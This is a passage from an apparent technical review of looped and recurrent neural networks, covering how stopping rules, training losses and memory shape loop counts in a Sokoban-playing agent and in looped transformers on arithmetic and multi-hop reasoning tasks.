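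Finally, the rule detects that the output has settled, which is different from detecting that information has arrived. Suppose only two moves are in contention. If the probability of the better one goes from 60% to 62% in one loop, the divergence is about 0.0008 and the agent stops. If it goes from 99% to 99.5%, the divergence is about 0.0019 and the agent continues, even though its choice is no longer in doubt. Some loops may therefore only raise the agent's confidence in a move it has already chosen.

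The rule can also stop the network too early. In the corridor levels of Bush and colleagues, an agent with a stability rule might settle on the wrong push and stop before the path from the far end reached the entrance. Training under such a rule should favour computations that keep changing the output until they finish, so the rule may also affect what the network learns.

In failed episodes, the loop count had no meaningful relationship with the number of remaining pushes. These positions must still have been winnable, since a lost position has no such number. If distance alone determined the loop count, the count should have risen with distance here too, as it did in solved episodes. The agent may have settled too soon in some of these positions and wavered in others. The possibility that it settled too soon also makes the rise in solved episodes harder to interpret. If stopping early on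 a long solution tends to lose the level, the long solutions left in the solved group will be those on which the agent ran longer.

### Later loops mostly improve the next push

Rusch and colleagues used probes to test whether the agent's internal state contained the pushes of an optimal solution. Each probe read the state of the whole board and predicted one of 16 combinations of box and direction, so random guessing would score about 6%.

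| Push to predict | Accuracy after loop 1 | Accuracy after loop 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Next | 50% | 75% |
| Fourth | 30% | 45% |
| Sixteenth | 27% | 30% |

Probes given only the board, before any loops, scored 27% on the next push and 16% on the sixteenth. The agent therefore has some information about distant pushes after one loop and gains very little from later loops.

If the plan grew outward from the player, the pattern would be different, because the near pushes would settle first and later loops would fill in the far ones. If it grew backward from the finished position, the far pushes should settle early, but accuracy for the sixteenth push never exceeds 30%. Rusch and colleagues suggest that the loops refine nearby decisions while the agent keeps only a coarse idea of the rest.

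The low scores may understate how far ahead the agent plans, because the probes tested for optimal pushes and the agent may be planning a different solution. A probe that reads the whole board also cannot show where a plan is spreading, unlike the single-square probes of Bush and colleagues.

### The same network can give different counts

Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, measured how much the count depends on the stopping rule. They trained looped transformers to evaluate arithmetic expressions modulo 23, with up to ten operations and at most six loops. They then applied several rules to the same trained network:

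| The network stops when | Average loops | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Its top answer is probable enough | 1.26 | 100.0% |
| Its predictions change little between loops | 2.32 | 99.9% |
| Its internal state changes little between loops | 5.80 | 99.5% |

The middle rule is the kind Looped Actor uses. Here it was no more accurate than the confidence rule but ran almost twice as long, partly because checking for change always requires another loop for comparison.

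Training also affected the number of loops needed, even with the same task and basic architecture. When the loss gave most weight to early loops, the networks needed an average of 1.4 loops to reach 95% accuracy. With equal weight on every loop, they needed 2.2. Networks that learned their own halting score alongside the task, under training that favored spreading exits evenly over the loops, needed about 4.5.

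The network's output stayed uncertain for more loops on harder expressions, so a higher iteration count can still indicate a harder input when the network and stopping rule are fixed. How steeply the count rises with difficulty is much less informative, because a different stopping rule or training loss could change it even if the task stayed the same.

### When one loop is one step

A puzzle with a known sequence of intermediate results lets researchers compare steps with loops more directly. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) gave looped transformers a starting entity and a list of relations to follow, as in "the spouse of the performer of X". Each relation is one hop to another entity. They compared two existing designs, both trained on at most 11 hops and only on the final answer.

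The first design always ran one loop per input symbol, and it learned to take one hop per loop. It kept the current entity at a fixed position at the end of the input, and its attention moved one relation along the list each loop. Liang and colleagues checked this by replacing the stored entity with one from another example. At hop 14, further than any training example went, the network applied the next relation in its own list to the substituted entity in 95% of cases.

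In training, the second design ran for a random number of loops between 2 and 8, regardless of the number of hops. Its intermediate entities appeared along the list itself, behind a front that advanced one to two positions per loop. At one hop per loop, it could not have finished an 11-hop question within 8 loops, so training favoured a faster front. This speed fits the number of iterations allowed in training, as do the speeds that Zhang and colleagues measured. The two designs also differ in other ways, so the loop schedule may not be the only cause.

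Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Inside the Loop*, that a network's speed depended on the number of loops it had. Their networks were given the links of a 16-node ring in shuffled order and had to output the node a given number of hops from a starting node. In a network with a four-layer block and eight loops, the intermediate nodes appeared one after another. On four-hop questions, probes could read the answer by layer 16, the end of the fourth loop. By substituting internal states from a run with a different starting node, the researchers confirmed that the network used these intermediate nodes to reach its answer.

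An ordinary transformer with 32 separate layers could learn the same task at a lower learning rate, but on four-hop questions the probes found nothing beyond the starting node in the first 25 layers. The three intermediate nodes and the answer all appeared between layers 26 and 30. On eight-hop questions, the nodes also appeared close together in the late layers. In such a network, the depth at which the answer appears is a poor indicator of how many hops the question needed.

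Extra loops can also help when a question has very few hops. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) trained looped transformers to answer two-hop questions by combining pairs of facts stored in their weights. Networks with two loops took 7,000 passes through the data to learn to combine facts that had never appeared together in training, while networks with four loops took 2,000. Running more loops at test time also let the networks answer questions with more hops than they had seen in training, but too many loops made the answers worse.

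### Where the steps break down

Liang and colleagues' network, which takes one hop per loop, could not do so indefinitely. With one loop per input symbol, it answered 70% of questions correctly at length 20 but under 2% at length 30. The network could still take a hop, but the stored entity it used as input had deteriorated. When the researchers replaced that entity with the one from the matching length-20 run at the same loop, accuracy on the next hop rose from 5.5% to 84%, averaged over hops 12 to 19.

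In the second design, an entity could remain readable after it stopped being useful to the network. Five loops after one entity first appeared, the network's output layers still identified it in 97% of cases. But when the researchers copied this older state to the front, the network gave the correct next entity a probability of only 4%, compared with 65% for a fresh copy. So, as with DT-Net's pixels, reading a result from a network doesn't show that the network can use it at that moment.

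Some tasks also need fewer steps than they appear to. In another of Liang and colleagues' tasks, each step multiplies a running number by an input, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed modulus. With a modulus of 50, multiplying by 10 leaves only five possible results, so most of the information from earlier steps is lost. Networks could answer long questions correctly even though the early intermediate results were barely detectable. With a prime modulus, multiplying by any number that isn't a multiple of it loses no information, and most of the networks failed on longer inputs.

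Solution length can overstate the computation required in the same way. A maze may have a 40-move route, but an agent that only has to choose the next move may need to examine just the first junction. If the iteration count then barely grew with path length, that would reflect a shortcut in the task, and the network could still be computing a wave over the part of the maze that determines the next move.

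### Memory in place of iterations

Looped Actor has no memory, so no computation carries over from earlier moves. This makes its loop counts easier to interpret, but it also makes the agent repeat a lot of work. At 8 loops per move, the agent runs through 480 transformer layers over a 30-move solution.

Anokhin and colleagues tested how many layers a Sokoban agent needs if it can continue its computation from one move to the next. Their agents ran each layer once per move. Agents with fewer layers in sequence had wider layers or more layers in parallel, which kept the computation per move roughly equal. The table shows the share of ordinary Boxoban test levels solved at the largest of three computation budgets.

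| Layers per move | With memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.2% | 4.6% |
| 2 | 98.5% | 52.9% |
| 4 | 98.7% | 78.5% |
| 8 | 95.7% | 92.0% |
| 16 | 88.6% | 93.0% |

Two layers with memory did better than 16 without it, so memory can evidently replace most of the sequential computation within a move. This is probably because the agent can keep improving its plan while it walks to the first box, although that would not help in the corridor levels.

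Part of the difference comes from how far information can travel through the network. The layers use 3×3 filters, so an agent with one layer and no memory can hardly relate distant squares. Agents without memory get most of the gain from added layers by the time they have 8, which is about the number information needs to cross the playable area. This pattern fits information spreading in straight lines at least as well as it fits a wave following winding routes, although the deeper agents also had narrower layers.

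The decline at 16 layers with memory may be a training problem. Anokhin and colleagues note that deep recurrent networks are harder to train when the learning signal covers only a limited number of past moves. They found the same early levelling-off in a simpler network without the LSTM's memory cells, so the general result does not depend on the LSTM design.

Rusch and colleagues leave open how a stopping rule should work in an agent with memory. If such an agent kept its plan, it might run many loops before the first move and only a few before later ones, without needing to pace. The number of loops before a later move would then depend on how much of the plan was unfinished, and might no longer rise with the number of remaining pushes.
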